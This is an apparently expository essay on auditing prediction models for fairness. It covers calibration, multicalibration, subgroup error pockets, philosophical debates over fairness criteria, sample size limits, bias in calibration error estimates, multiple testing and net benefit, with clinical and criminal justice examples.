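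Corbett-Davies and Goel connect this problem with redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, which US lenders used against Black borrowers. Suppose a neighbourhood has 1,000 loan applicants, most of them Black. Judging by income and credit history, 800 have a 5% risk of default and 200 have a 25% risk. A bank that looks only at the address gives all of them a score of 9%, the neighbourhood average. If it refuses anyone above 8%, it turns down all 1,000, including the 800 whose risk is only 5%. The bank's scores are still calibrated by race as long as Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default at the same rate.

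An auditor can check whether a developer left out useful information by training a comparison model on all the available data and measuring how much better it ranks people. This won't show the developer's motive, but the harm is the same whether the omission was malicious or careless.

### Pockets inside a group

A score can also be calibrated for a group as a whole but wrong for some of its members. In A, 260 patients have a corrected score of 31%, and 80 of them have a complication. Suppose that 130 of the 260 have diabetes, and that 60 of those have a complication, compared with 20 of the other 130. The actual risk is then 46% for the patients with diabetes and 15% for the rest. A's calibration curve is still perfect, but doctors who perform the risky operation only on patients with a score of at least 40% would refuse it to the patients with diabetes, who on average would benefit.

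In 2018, Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, for problems like this. The developer chooses a large collection of subgroups, such as every group that a few of the inputs can define. For every subgroup S in the collection and every score v, the scores must satisfy

|event rate among people in S with score v − v| ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance. A typical algorithm looks for a subgroup and a score that break the rule, corrects the scores of those people, and repeats the search until it finds no more violations. In the example it would move the patients with diabetes to 46% and the others to 15%. The drawback is the amount of data this takes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, put the usual minimum for methods that find or repair such subgroups at tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

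Their own test, which Dominique and colleagues used on the melanoma detectors, checks only whether a badly calibrated subgroup exists, but it can also suggest how large the subgroup is. The auditor adds up the errors, starting with the people whose scores are likely to be most wrong. If the running total peaks early, that suggests a small subgroup, while a late peak suggests a widespread problem.

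In simulations, this test detected miscalibration more often than the existing tests did. Feng and colleagues then tried it on two real models with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. A model that predicts readmissions to Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital overestimated risk for what seemed to be a small subgroup. Apart from the score, the most useful variable for finding those patients was how often they had been in contact with the hospital, which the researchers consider a good proxy for social and medical need. A model that detects toxic comments on social media underestimated toxicity much more widely. Apart from the score, the most useful variable for finding those comments was whether they related to Black identities.

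A method from November 2026 tries to show where the errors are. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, divide people into "pockets" whose members are similar in the ways that matter for the outcome:

1. On one part of the data, the auditor trains a random forest to predict the outcome. Two people count as similar if many of its decision trees sort them into the same final branch, and a clustering algorithm turns these similarities into pockets. A second set of pockets, based on a simpler linear model, catches errors that follow one strong predictor.
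2. The auditor fixes the pockets and assigns new people to them.
3. For each pocket, the auditor calculates the average score minus the average outcome, and the difference in that error between demographic groups. The margins of error allow for the number of pockets tested.

The third step distinguishes between two explanations for a gap between groups. Members of one group may be concentrated in pockets where the model predicts poorly for everyone, or the model may predict worse for them than for others in the same pocket.

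Modenesi and colleagues applied the method to synthetic records that Obermeyer's team released, after converting the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The predictions averaged 1.35 conditions, very close to the observed average of 1.36. But the score underpredicted by 0.78 conditions in one of five pockets, made up of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, who were a third of the data. It overpredicted in the other four.

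Both explanations applied. The underpredicted pocket contained 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the white patients'. Within that pocket, the score also underpredicted Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. A model trained on illness had no detectable error in any pocket. A model trained on cost also overpredicted women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which a check by race alone would have missed.

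The researchers also examined APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, using 20,923 stays at 40 hospitals:

| Pocket | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All stays | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| Mostly ventilated patients | 21.2% | 16.9% |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Low risk | 5.4% | 2.4% |

Lowering every score by the same proportion would correct the average but make the moderate-risk predictions too low. This analysis was exploratory, and the error for ventilated patients would not meet the stricter statistical standard that the researchers' simulations suggest. The audit found no racial gap in the only two pockets with enough data to compare Black and white patients.

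In simulations with planted errors, the method located gaps between demographic groups better than the strongest alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios. When the error affected everyone in one region of the data, it beat every alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios with small errors and 8 of 15 with larger ones. It does badly when an error is unrelated to what predicts the outcome, because the pockets then mix the affected people with everyone else. Like any audit against recorded outcomes, it also can't detect label bias. It exposed the problem with the commercial score only because the data also contained a measure of illness.

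### A fair predictor that fails most tests

These cases leave open whether a fair model has to be calibrated. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends calibration in *On statistical criteria of algorithmic fairness* (2021) with a thought experiment. Each person holds a coin with a known chance of landing heads and enters one of two rooms at random. An algorithm reads each coin's chance of heads, reports it as the score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

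Suppose room A has ten coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten with a 10% chance, while room B has ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance. We expect half the coins in each room to land heads. But if we predict heads for every coin with a better than even chance of it, the expected true positive rate is 90% in A and 60% in B, and the expected false positive rate is 10% in A and 40% in B. A prediction of heads is right 90% of the time in A and 60% of the time in B.

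Hedden argues that this algorithm treats nobody unfairly, because it uses the best possible information and ignores the rooms. If a perfectly fair algorithm can fail a criterion, then fairness does not require that criterion. This rules out every criterion Hedden considers except calibration within groups. Hedden also argues for calibration directly, because without it the same score would be evidence of different risks depending on a person's group.

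The argument is strong against the criteria that fail, because one counterexample is enough to show that fairness doesn't require a criterion. It gives much weaker support to calibration, because holding in one case doesn't prove that fairness requires it in every other. The case also makes calibration unusually easy to satisfy, since the scores are the true chances and so are right for any subgroup that someone could pick out before the toss. Real risk scores are not the true chances, and racial groups, unlike the rooms, have different histories that can affect both the inputs and the label.

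### Against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, starts from decisions. Anyone who acts on an uncertain prediction exposes people to the risk of a mistake, and a fair procedure gives that risk its proper weight by setting the right threshold. If TP, FP, TN and FN are the values of the four possible results, the best threshold in a simple model is

p* = (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN).

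If a missed complication is four times as bad as needless monitoring, and correct decisions count as zero harm, the risk threshold for monitoring is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

Miscalibration can lead to unequal treatment even when everyone faces the same threshold. Suppose a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants. If a judge detained everyone with an 8, 20% of the white defendants detained would not have been rearrested, compared with 40% of the Black defendants, as if Black defendants' freedom mattered less. Long concludes that fairness requires calibration once the thresholds are right, but that calibration is not enough, because a calibrated procedure can still be needlessly inaccurate, as the redlining bank's was.

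Long uses a grading example to reject equal false positive rates as a requirement for fairness. In one discussion section, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, while a second section has the opposite mix. The lecturer's Bs are correct 80% of the time in both sections. In the first, 2 of the lecturer's 10 Bs go to papers that deserved an A, and in the second, 4 of 20 do. The lecturer therefore wrongly gives a B to 10% of the papers that deserved an A in the first section and 40% in the second.

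Long argues that a student in the second section who wrongly got a B has no reason to wish for a place in the first, because the lecturer would have graded the paper the same way there. On his account, the student therefore can't complain that this difference makes the procedure unfair to the second section, and if nobody has that complaint, the procedure is not unfair to it. The section with the higher false positive rate can even be the one treated better. If the lecturer marked the first section more harshly and gave 12 Bs, 3 of them wrongly, its false positive rate would rise only to 15%, but the student would be better off in the second section, where the rate is 40%.

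Long adds that equalising false positive rates can lead to absurd decisions. Suppose a city gives cash to people with a high risk of rearrest. Black defendants in Broward County have the higher base rate of rearrest, so equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for them, and fewer of them would get the money.

The grading example leaves out why the false positive rates differ. If every paper that deserved an A had the same chance of wrongly getting a B, the two sections would have the same rate, so the A papers in the second section must look more like B papers to the lecturer. Whether that is unfair depends on the cause. The resemblance may be accidental in essays, but heavier policing may have given some defendants longer arrest records than others who behaved the same way. Those defendants would have good reason to wish they had belonged to the other group.

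Long accepts that arrests may be a biased measure of crime, but treats this as miscalibration, which courts should correct directly. That is reasonable if someone can measure the bias. If nobody can, a gap in false positive rates may be one of the few visible signs of it, and Long says such a gap is a reason to look more closely. Long also accepts that a high false positive rate can damage a whole community, which would justify a higher threshold for its members.

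The legal scholar Deborah Hellman takes the opposite side. She argues that predictive accuracy mainly concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness also concerns what the judge does. She thinks unequal error rates matter when they mean that the court weighs wrongful punishment against wrongful release differently for different groups. Long would agree that such weighing is unfair, but a single threshold applied to accurate scores produces unequal error rates even when the court weighs the two errors the same way for every group.

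### Does the answer depend on the use?

Loi and Heitz (2021) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that no single answer fits every use. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination and adopt a definition by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, which in most cases requires that a practice leave members of a socially important group worse off than others.

In the first case, Ann and Bob choose films using a score that they treat as the probability of enjoying each one. A good film is worth +1, a bad one −1, and skipping a film 0. A film with probability p of being good is therefore worth 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch it if p is above 0.5. Ann's scores are calibrated, and if all values of p are equally common, she gains 0.25 per recommendation on average. The system's scores for men are wrong, so Bob watches some films he should skip, skips some he should watch,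 and gains less than Ann. Since this happens to men in general, the system discriminates against them.

Equal error rates might not protect Bob. Suppose men and women are misled into watching a film equally often, but the films men watch by mistake have a 10% chance of being good, while those women watch by mistake have a 40% chance. A man then loses 0.8 on average from each mistake, and a woman loses 0.2.

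In the second case, a judge decides on parole using a label of high or low risk. The judge uses different thresholds for men and women, chosen to equalise error rates, so "high risk" means a different chance of reoffending for each sex. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each person who stays in prison but would not have reoffended. Among people who would not reoffend, the average harm is then the false positive rate, which is the same for men and women. Neither group is worse off, so there is no discrimination, although the label is not calibrated.

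That conclusion depends heavily on how Loi and Heitz count harm. If the false positive rate is 20% for both sexes, but 50% of the men and 80% of the women would not reoffend, then 10% of all the men and 16% of all the women stay in prison needlessly. Women are therefore worse off when harm is measured as a share of everyone in each group, which is how Amsterdam measured the burden of its fraud investigations. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that other ways of counting could lead to other requirements. The underlying scores in their example are also calibrated, and only the two-level label is not. The example therefore shows that fairness may not require equal predictive values, but it does not show that fairness may not require calibrated scores.

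Their broader point about context still seems right. Paulus and Kent make a similar distinction in medicine. In some decisions, such as whether to start a drug with side effects, patient and doctor both want the most accurate score. In others, every patient would prefer a high score, as on a transplant list, or everyone would prefer a low one, as in screening for child abuse. Paulus and Kent think questions of fairness arise only in the second kind of decision, because people's interests conflict. But accuracy matters in both kinds, and a miscalibrated score can harm one group more than another even when nobody is competing.

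### Which group does a score describe?

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges the premise, shared by many of calibration's defenders and critics, that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for people in different groups. Hu points out that everyone belongs to many groups, so a patient in group A may also be a woman, a smoker and a person with diabetes. Her score of 31% matches the event rate among A's patients with that score, but the rate among those with diabetes is 46%. Calibration within A gives no reason to think that A is the right group for interpreting her score.

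A developer also cannot calibrate an imperfect model for every possible group, because one can always define a group that contains only the people it got wrong, and the scores will be miscalibrated there. So unless prediction is perfect, everyone belongs to some groups in which the scores are calibrated and others in which they are not. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which goes back to John Venn in the nineteenth century. Paulus and Kent reach a similar view from medicine. Nobody can measure a patient's risk directly, as they would blood pressure, so it has to be estimated from other people who seem similar, and different definitions of similarity can give very different estimates.

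Hu extends the objection to every group statistic used to judge whether individuals receive fair treatment. The false positive rate that applies to a defendant also depends on the group chosen to calculate it. For example, the rate may be 45% among Black defendants but different among Black defendants over 40.

One reply is that fairness concerns only certain groups. Loi and Heitz limit their analysis to socially important ones, such as sex or ethnicity, and exclude groups like people with even house numbers. This explains why an auditor should check calibration by race, but not why race should determine how to interpret one person's score. Another reply is to exclude groups that nobody could identify in advance. For example, the people the model got wrong can be identified only in hindsight, so no decision maker could have treated them differently. Multicalibration takes this approach by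 requiring accuracy for every subgroup in a specified collection. This reduces the problem, but somebody still has to choose the collection.

Hu's argument is convincing against the idea that calibration by race guarantees each person a fair score, but much weaker against using calibration to find errors. Doctors who know that the base PREVENT equation overpredicts risk for Korean adults still can't tell what any one patient's risk is, but they do know that some Korean patients may be getting statins they don't need.

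## How sure can an audit be when groups are small?

An auditor can pick a narrower group, such as Korean women over 70 instead of Asian adults, and get figures that describe its members more closely. But a narrower group has fewer members, so chance affects the figures more. The size of this effect depends on the measure, because different measures are calculated from different members of the group.

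### What 50 events can show

Suppose the hospital's audit data include only 500 patients from group A, of whom 50 have a complication. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals. If the auditor repeated the audit many times with new patients, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

| Measure | Based on | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 50 patients with a complication | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
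| False positive rate | 450 patients without one | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| AUC | 22,500 pairs, one patient of each kind | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| O/E ratio, original scores | all 500 patients | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.92 |

The first interval comes from the usual formula for a proportion:

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) = 0.80 ± 0.11.

The AUC uses thousands of pairs, but each includes one of the same 50 patients, so it is much less precise than the number of pairs suggests.

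The observed-to-expected ratio uses everyone's score, but its numerator is a count of events. A count of 50 typically varies by about 14% (1/√50), so the 95% interval extends about 28% either way. The auditor can only just tell that A's original scores are too high. With 25 events, the interval would reach 1 and the auditor could not tell.

Adding patients without adding events hardly narrows the interval for this ratio. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, an article on surgery for ovarian cancer, calculates that an interval 0.2 wide would require 1,538 patients if 20% of them have the event and 18,839 if 2% do. The second sample is 12 times as large, but it would contain a similar number of events, about 380 compared with 310.

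### How many events are enough?

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset. They recommend at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that common rules of thumb require 100 people with the event and 100 without for the AUC and calibration slope, and 200 of each for a calibration curve. A curve needs more people because it divides the events among many levels of risk. They simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated Covid-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 0% to 30%.

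Riley and colleagues treat these rules only as a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the scores are spread. They advise researchers to choose an acceptable interval width for each measure, calculate the sample size each one needs, and use the largest. Free software does the calculation. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) adds a direct formula for the sample size the AUC needs, which previously required a numerical search.

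This guidance is for validating a model in one population, so an auditor who wants to judge each group separately needs enough events in each. If a group makes up 5% of patients and 10% of its members have the event, the auditor needs 20,000 patients in total to get 100 events from that group.

In a Covid-19 example from *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025), judging a model's net benefit took considerably fewer patients than estimating its calibration precisely. An auditor may therefore be able to judge whether a model helps a small group before the group has enough events for a good calibration curve.

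A model's predictions can also be less certain for small groups. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, estimated the uncertainty in a kidney injury model developed on 795 patients, well above the minimum of 511 given by an earlier method. The 95% interval around a patient's predicted risk would be 13 percentage points wide on average for white patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients.

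### Why small groups look worse calibrated

Small samples make most measures noisier, and they also push the expected calibration error (ECE) upward. Chance makes every observed rate differ a little from the prediction, and these differences can't cancel because the ECE averages absolute gaps.

Suppose we use A's corrected scores, which are exactly right. An audit of 500 patients would still find an ECE of about 1.3 percentage points on average, and an audit of 5,000 would find about 0.4. If an auditor compared a group of 500 with an equally well calibrated group of 5,000, the smaller group would look about three times as badly calibrated.

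Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this "folding". Estimates of a small error fall on both sides of zero, and taking the absolute value folds the negative ones over onto the positive side. If the true error is zero and the estimate has a standard error of σ, the average absolute error is

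σ × √(2/π), or about 0.8σ.

In one example, a true calibration error of 1 percentage point looks like 2.5 points on average, while a true error of 4.5 points looks like 4.7. The bias is therefore worst when the model is well calibrated.

They also measured the bias in data from a large trial of heart attack treatments, in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. They used the integrated calibration index, which resembles the ECE but averages the gaps along a smooth curve. They compared a well-calibrated model developed from 8,830 patients with a model developed from only 500 that was not well calibrated.

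| Average calibration error, per thousand | 500 test patients | 32,000 test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated model | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| Poorly calibrated model | 19.4 | 15.9 |

With 500 test patients, even a perfect model would have had an error of about 12.0. The good model tested on the small sample looked nearly as bad as the poor model tested on the large one.

### Less biased estimates

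Petersen and colleagues had warned in 2023 that this bias could make auditors see unfairness where there was only a difference in group size. They proposed a less biased estimator, which combines two earlier methods:

1. Sort the group by score and divide it into bins of equal size. Use as many bins as possible while the observed event rate still rises from each bin to the next, with at least 10 people in each.
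2. Square the gap between the predicted and observed rate in each bin, and subtract the amount that chance alone would add on average.
3. Average the results and take the square root.

Squaring makes the correction simple. If the true error is e, the average squared estimate is e² + σ², so the auditor only has to estimate σ² and subtract it. In simulations with one well-calibrated and one badly calibrated model, this estimator was more reliable than the ordinary ECE and than either of the methods it combines.

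A less biased estimate can still be very imprecise. Petersen and colleagues applied their less biased estimate to 4,652 records of young offenders in Catalonia, keeping 20% of the records for testing and examining 41 overlapping groups with at least 100 people each. The uncertainty in the small groups made it nearly impossible to say whether the model was fair. In their much larger depression registry, they could see that some groups had better calibration than others.

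In November 2026, Sadatsafavi and colleagues proposed four ways to correct the bias while keeping the absolute error. Two estimate the bias by treating the observed error as the true one, then subtract that bias from the observed error. The other two search for the true error that would produce the observed one on average. The version that usually worked best shrinks the whole error curve by a single factor. In simulations where the true error was zero, it cut the average estimate from 24.5 to 8.3 per thousand. For miscalibrated models, it sometimes corrected too much, and its estimates were on average about as far from the truth as the uncorrected ones.

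Auditors usually calculate a confidence interval for calibration error by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from their own data and repeating the calculation on each. Every uncorrected result is above zero, so the interval excludes zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. Such an interval is therefore not evidence of miscalibration.

### A false gap from tied scores

Programming details can create calibration gaps too. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) studied software that estimates the probability that a picture of a face is fake. An early version reported significant calibration differences by gender, age and skin appearance, but all of them disappeared after Biswas corrected how the ECE calculation handled tied scores.

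The calculation sorted the pictures by score and cut the list into 15 equal bins. A common recalibration method had given whole ranges of pictures the same score. The sorting program left tied pictures in their original order, and the file listed real and fake pictures separately, so some bins contained only real pictures and others only fake ones.

In one test, every picture had a score of 83.8% and 83.0% were fake, so the calibration error should have been 0.008. The program reported 0.268 because it compared 83.8% with 0% in the bins of real pictures and with 100% in the bins of fake ones.

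The hospital could make the same mistake. If its file lists A's 1,000 patients starting with those who had no complications, calculating the ECE with ten equal bins gives about 10 percentage points for the corrected scores, even though those scores are exactly right.

Biswas fixed the problem by putting tied pictures in random order, and the results then agreed with a calculation that keeps tied scores together. The measured error fell in every subgroup. For middle-aged people, the worst case, it fell from 0.115 to 0.066. The difference in error between men and women was then −0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.002.

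The corrected results don't prove that calibration is equal. The evaluation data had 11,190 pictures of only 70 people, and pictures of the same person are not independent evidence. Biswas therefore resampled people rather than individual pictures when calculating the intervals. The interval for the gap between the worst age group and everyone together ran from −0.018 to 0.062, so a gap of 6 percentage points remains possible.

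### Many comparisons

An auditor who makes many comparisons will find some gaps by chance. If there are no real gaps and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an auditor reports. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first of m with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on. The auditor then reports every gap up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the auditor would report the first three gaps, but only the first under Bonferroni.

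Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used the Benjamini-Hochberg method in a test of how audits themselves can fail. They simulated patients for 16 prediction tasks, planted differences between groups, and compared groups by 15 characteristics, which made 240 tests. Their measure was the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. These are some of the average results:

| Characteristic | Largest gap | Events in the smallest group | Tasks with a significant gap |
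|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.274 | 9 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.185 | 123 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.113 | 30 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.034 | 149 | 0 of 16 |
| Race and insurance combined | 0.703 | 3 | not tested |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security, but the evidence for it was weaker because one racial group had so few events.

Roy and colleagues also calculated the smallest gap that each comparison could detect 80% of the time:

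2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n),

where n is the number of events in the smallest group and p is the assumed true positive rate. With 50 events and a rate of 0.80, the smallest detectable gap is 22 percentage points. For 12 of the 15 characteristics, the observed gap was below this limit. Ten of those 12 still had a significant gap in at least some tasks, so the limit is only a rough guide.

Detecting small gaps takes very large samples. According to the article, an audit with about 8,000 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 percentage points, but the article's own table gives 73%. With 500 people per group, the chance is 9%. Half of the groups in the simulation had about 300 people or fewer. These figures describe the method and don't measure how common such gaps are among real patients.

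### Groups within groups

Combining characteristics quickly leaves too few people in each group. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups from six characteristics, including nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. An audit of 10,000 people would average fewer than four per group.

The largest gap among many small groups is also misleading. If 14 groups all had a true positive rate of 0.80 and 50 events each, the highest and lowest estimates would typically differ by 19 percentage points by chance alone. The gap of 0.703 in the simulation came from groups with far fewer events, and Roy and colleagues don't claim it as a finding.

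One proposed solution multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population, so that noisy estimates for small groups count less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. If the limit on the weighted gap is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never cause the model to fail, even if every prediction about its members is wrong. Collecting more data on the group could raise its share and cause a model that had passed to fail.

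### No gap found, or a small gap shown

A non-significant result can mean that there is no gap or that the audit couldn't detect one. In the KAISEN simulation, the average gap by age was 0.113, but the smallest detectable gap was 0.33, so the lack of significant results is only weak evidence that the model treated age groups equally.

Himmelreich and colleagues describe two ways to handle this uncertainty when the auditor requires a minimum level of performance in every group. An "optimist" passes the model unless the data show that some group falls below the minimum. A "pessimist" fails it unless the data show that every group is above the minimum.

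Suppose the hospital requires a true positive rate of at least 0.75, and A's estimate is 0.80 from 50 events. The one-sided limits are 0.71 and 0.89. A passes the optimist's test because the upper limit is above 0.75, but fails the pessimist's test because the lower limit is below it. With 200 events and the same estimate, the lower limit would be just above 0.75, and A would pass both. The optimist's test can reward a developer for not collecting data, since a group with very few events almost never fails. The pessimist's test makes the developer responsible for collecting enough data, which makes more sense when a missed complication could kill someone.

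To show that the gap between two groups is small, an auditor has to choose the largest acceptable gap and check that the whole confidence interval lies within it. If group A has 50 events, group B has 200 and both have an estimated true positive rate of 0.80, the interval for the gap runs from −12 to +12 percentage points. Showing that the gap is no larger than 5 points would take about 490 events in each group, even if the two estimates were identical. At A's base rate of 10%, that means about 4,900 patients from A.

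## What should a fairness audit report?

An auditor has to decide which gap matters before collecting data on thousands of patients to show that it is small. The choice depends on how people use the score.

If a hospital monitors everyone whose predicted risk is above a fixed threshold, the mistakes that affect patients happen at that threshold, so the auditor should start with the true and false positive rates in each group, and with whether flagging patients does each group more good than harm. If a doctor tells patients their risk, the number has to be right, so each group's calibration curve matters most. If a clinic fills 50 places from the top of a list, the order matters most, so the auditor should compare the event rates of patients from different groups at the same rank.

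One score often has several uses, and the hospital's original scores are safe for only some of them. An audit should therefore list every use, with its threshold and what happens when the score flags someone. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) recommends auditing a clinical model's fairness only if the auditor can relate the fairness measures to the effects of the care the model guides.

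### Verdicts on 63 metrics

The review by Matos and colleagues gives detailed advice on choosing measures in medicine. They found 42 relevant articles published between 2014 and October 2024, which contained 63 fairness metrics. Only 19 of these came from health care. Thirty-three of the metrics depend on a threshold, and only one of those assesses clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm. Of the other 30, twelve compare ranking and five compare calibration.

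| Measure compared between groups | Verdict | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (equal opportunity) | Use with caution | Report it with the false positive rate; thresholds are often arbitrary |
| Equalized odds | Inadvisable | Combining two rates makes the result hard to interpret |
| Balanced accuracy | Inadvisable | It treats all errors alike and can favour a flawed model |
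| AUC | Recommended | Pair it with a calibration measure |
| Calibration summaries, such as the expected calibration error | Use with caution | Add a calibration plot for each group and a ranking measure |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended | There must be a clear clinical reason for it |

The review objects to equalized odds because it merges two rates, but accepts the same rates reported side by side. It is cautious about calibration partly because the definitions lack detail and partly because some summary numbers hide the direction of the error.

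These verdicts rest on the reviewers' judgment and are not entirely consistent. The reviewers reject cross-group AUCs partly for lack of clinical validation, but recommend subgroup net benefit even though they say it also needs more testing.

In their review, Matos and colleagues advise auditors to ask first whether the recorded outcomes are a fair standard. If not, they suggest measures that ignore outcomes, such as the share of each group that the model flags. They add that such a measure might have sooner exposed the bias in the algorithm that predicted medical costs. This is doubtful, because Black patients made up 12% of the patients in Obermeyer's study but 17.7% of those whom the algorithm selected automatically. If auditors had compared these shares, the algorithm would have appeared to favour Black patients.

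The review also proposes aiming for a minimum acceptable performance for every group, rather than aiming for equality. Under that standard, a developer gains nothing by making the model worse for the group it serves best.

### When better scores look worse

The complaint that balanced accuracy can favour a flawed model comes from work on proper measures. A measure is proper if, on average, no predictions can score better on it than the true risks. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures and found that every classification measure, including accuracy and the true positive rate, is improper at most thresholds doctors would use.

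Group B in the running example shows how this happens. Suppose the hospital gives a cheap blood test to everyone with a risk of at least 5%. B's low scorers have an original score of 4.2%, so the hospital tests only the 320 high scorers, and the balanced error rate is 0.20. Their corrected score is 5.9%, so with the corrected scores the hospital tests everyone in B. Testing everyone is the right decision at this threshold, but it raises the balanced error rate to 0.50.

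Van Calster and colleagues saw the same thing in a real model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. Recalibration improved every strictly proper measure but worsened most of the summary measures of classification.

Guidance for medical prediction models recommends that every evaluation include the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the scores of people with and without the event. Researchers may add error rates and predictive values as description. In some settings, a fairness audit should give error rates more weight than this, because the false positive rate matters more to a defendant or a welfare applicant who has done nothing wrong, whether or not it is a proper measure.

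### Net benefit

Net benefit counts the people whom a model rightly flags and subtracts a penalty for those it wrongly flags:

NB = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of people and t is the threshold. The threshold sets the penalty, so at 20% a false positive costs a quarter of what a true positive is worth.

At that threshold, the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.035 in A and 0.16 − 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.12 in B. The net benefit per patient is more than three times as high in B, even though the error rates are equal.

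This gap comes from the groups' different base rates and isn't evidence of unfairness. Net benefit can't exceed the base rate, so even a perfect model would reach only 0.10 in A and 0.20 in B. A also has more patients without complications, and so more false positives at the same false positive rate. Dividing each group's net benefit by its base rate gives 0.35 in A and 0.60 in B, which still differ only because the base rates do.

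Comparing the model with simple alternatives inside each group is more informative. One such alternative, treating nobody, always has a net benefit of zero. The table uses the original scores.

| Threshold | A, using the model | A, treating everyone | B, using the model | B, treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (blood test) | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.152 | 0.158 |
| 20% (monitoring) | 0.035 | −0.125 | 0.120 | 0.000 |
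| 40% (risky operation) | −0.040 | −0.500 | 0.053 | −0.333 |

At 20%, the model beats both alternatives in both groups. At 5%, patients in group B would do slightly better if the hospital tested everyone, and at 40%, patients in group A would do better if it operated on nobody. Error rates are the same in every row, so they would not reveal either problem.

Doctors often disagree about the threshold. For the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from several countries suggested values from 5% to 40%. An auditor can plot net benefit over this whole range for each group. These plots, called decision curves, show whether the conclusion depends on which threshold is used.

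### Groups that start out less healthy

Ordinary net benefit gives a policy of treating nobody a value of zero in every group, although that policy hurts a group with more illness more. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, put the difference back:

sNB = 1 − p + λ × NB,

where p is the group's base rate and λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents. A value of 1 means that the outcome places no burden on the group.

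Suppose monitoring prevents half the harm of a complication. Without the model, the subgroup net benefit is 0.90 in group A and 0.80 in group B. With the model, it is 0.918 in A and 0.860 in B. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.058 because B gains more, so in this example the unequal net benefit makes the groups' health more equal.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the measure on records from UK Biobank, a large health study. Their first model predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could refer people with a risk of at least 15% to a lifestyle programme. They set λ at 0.58, the reduction in risk reported for one such programme. The results for 477,558 people, per 10,000, were:

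| Ethnic group | Nobody referred | Model that includes ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

The model narrowed the gap between white and Asian people by 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). A version without ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian people, and their benefit was 32 lower than with the full model, so more than half of their gain came from including ethnicity.

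Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but it made both groups worse off. An auditor should therefore report the level in each group as well as the gap. The figure of 25 looks too large, though, because the formula gives about 14 when λ is 0.58 and gives 25 only if the programme prevents every case. If the other results share this discrepancy, the real gains are little more than half those reported.

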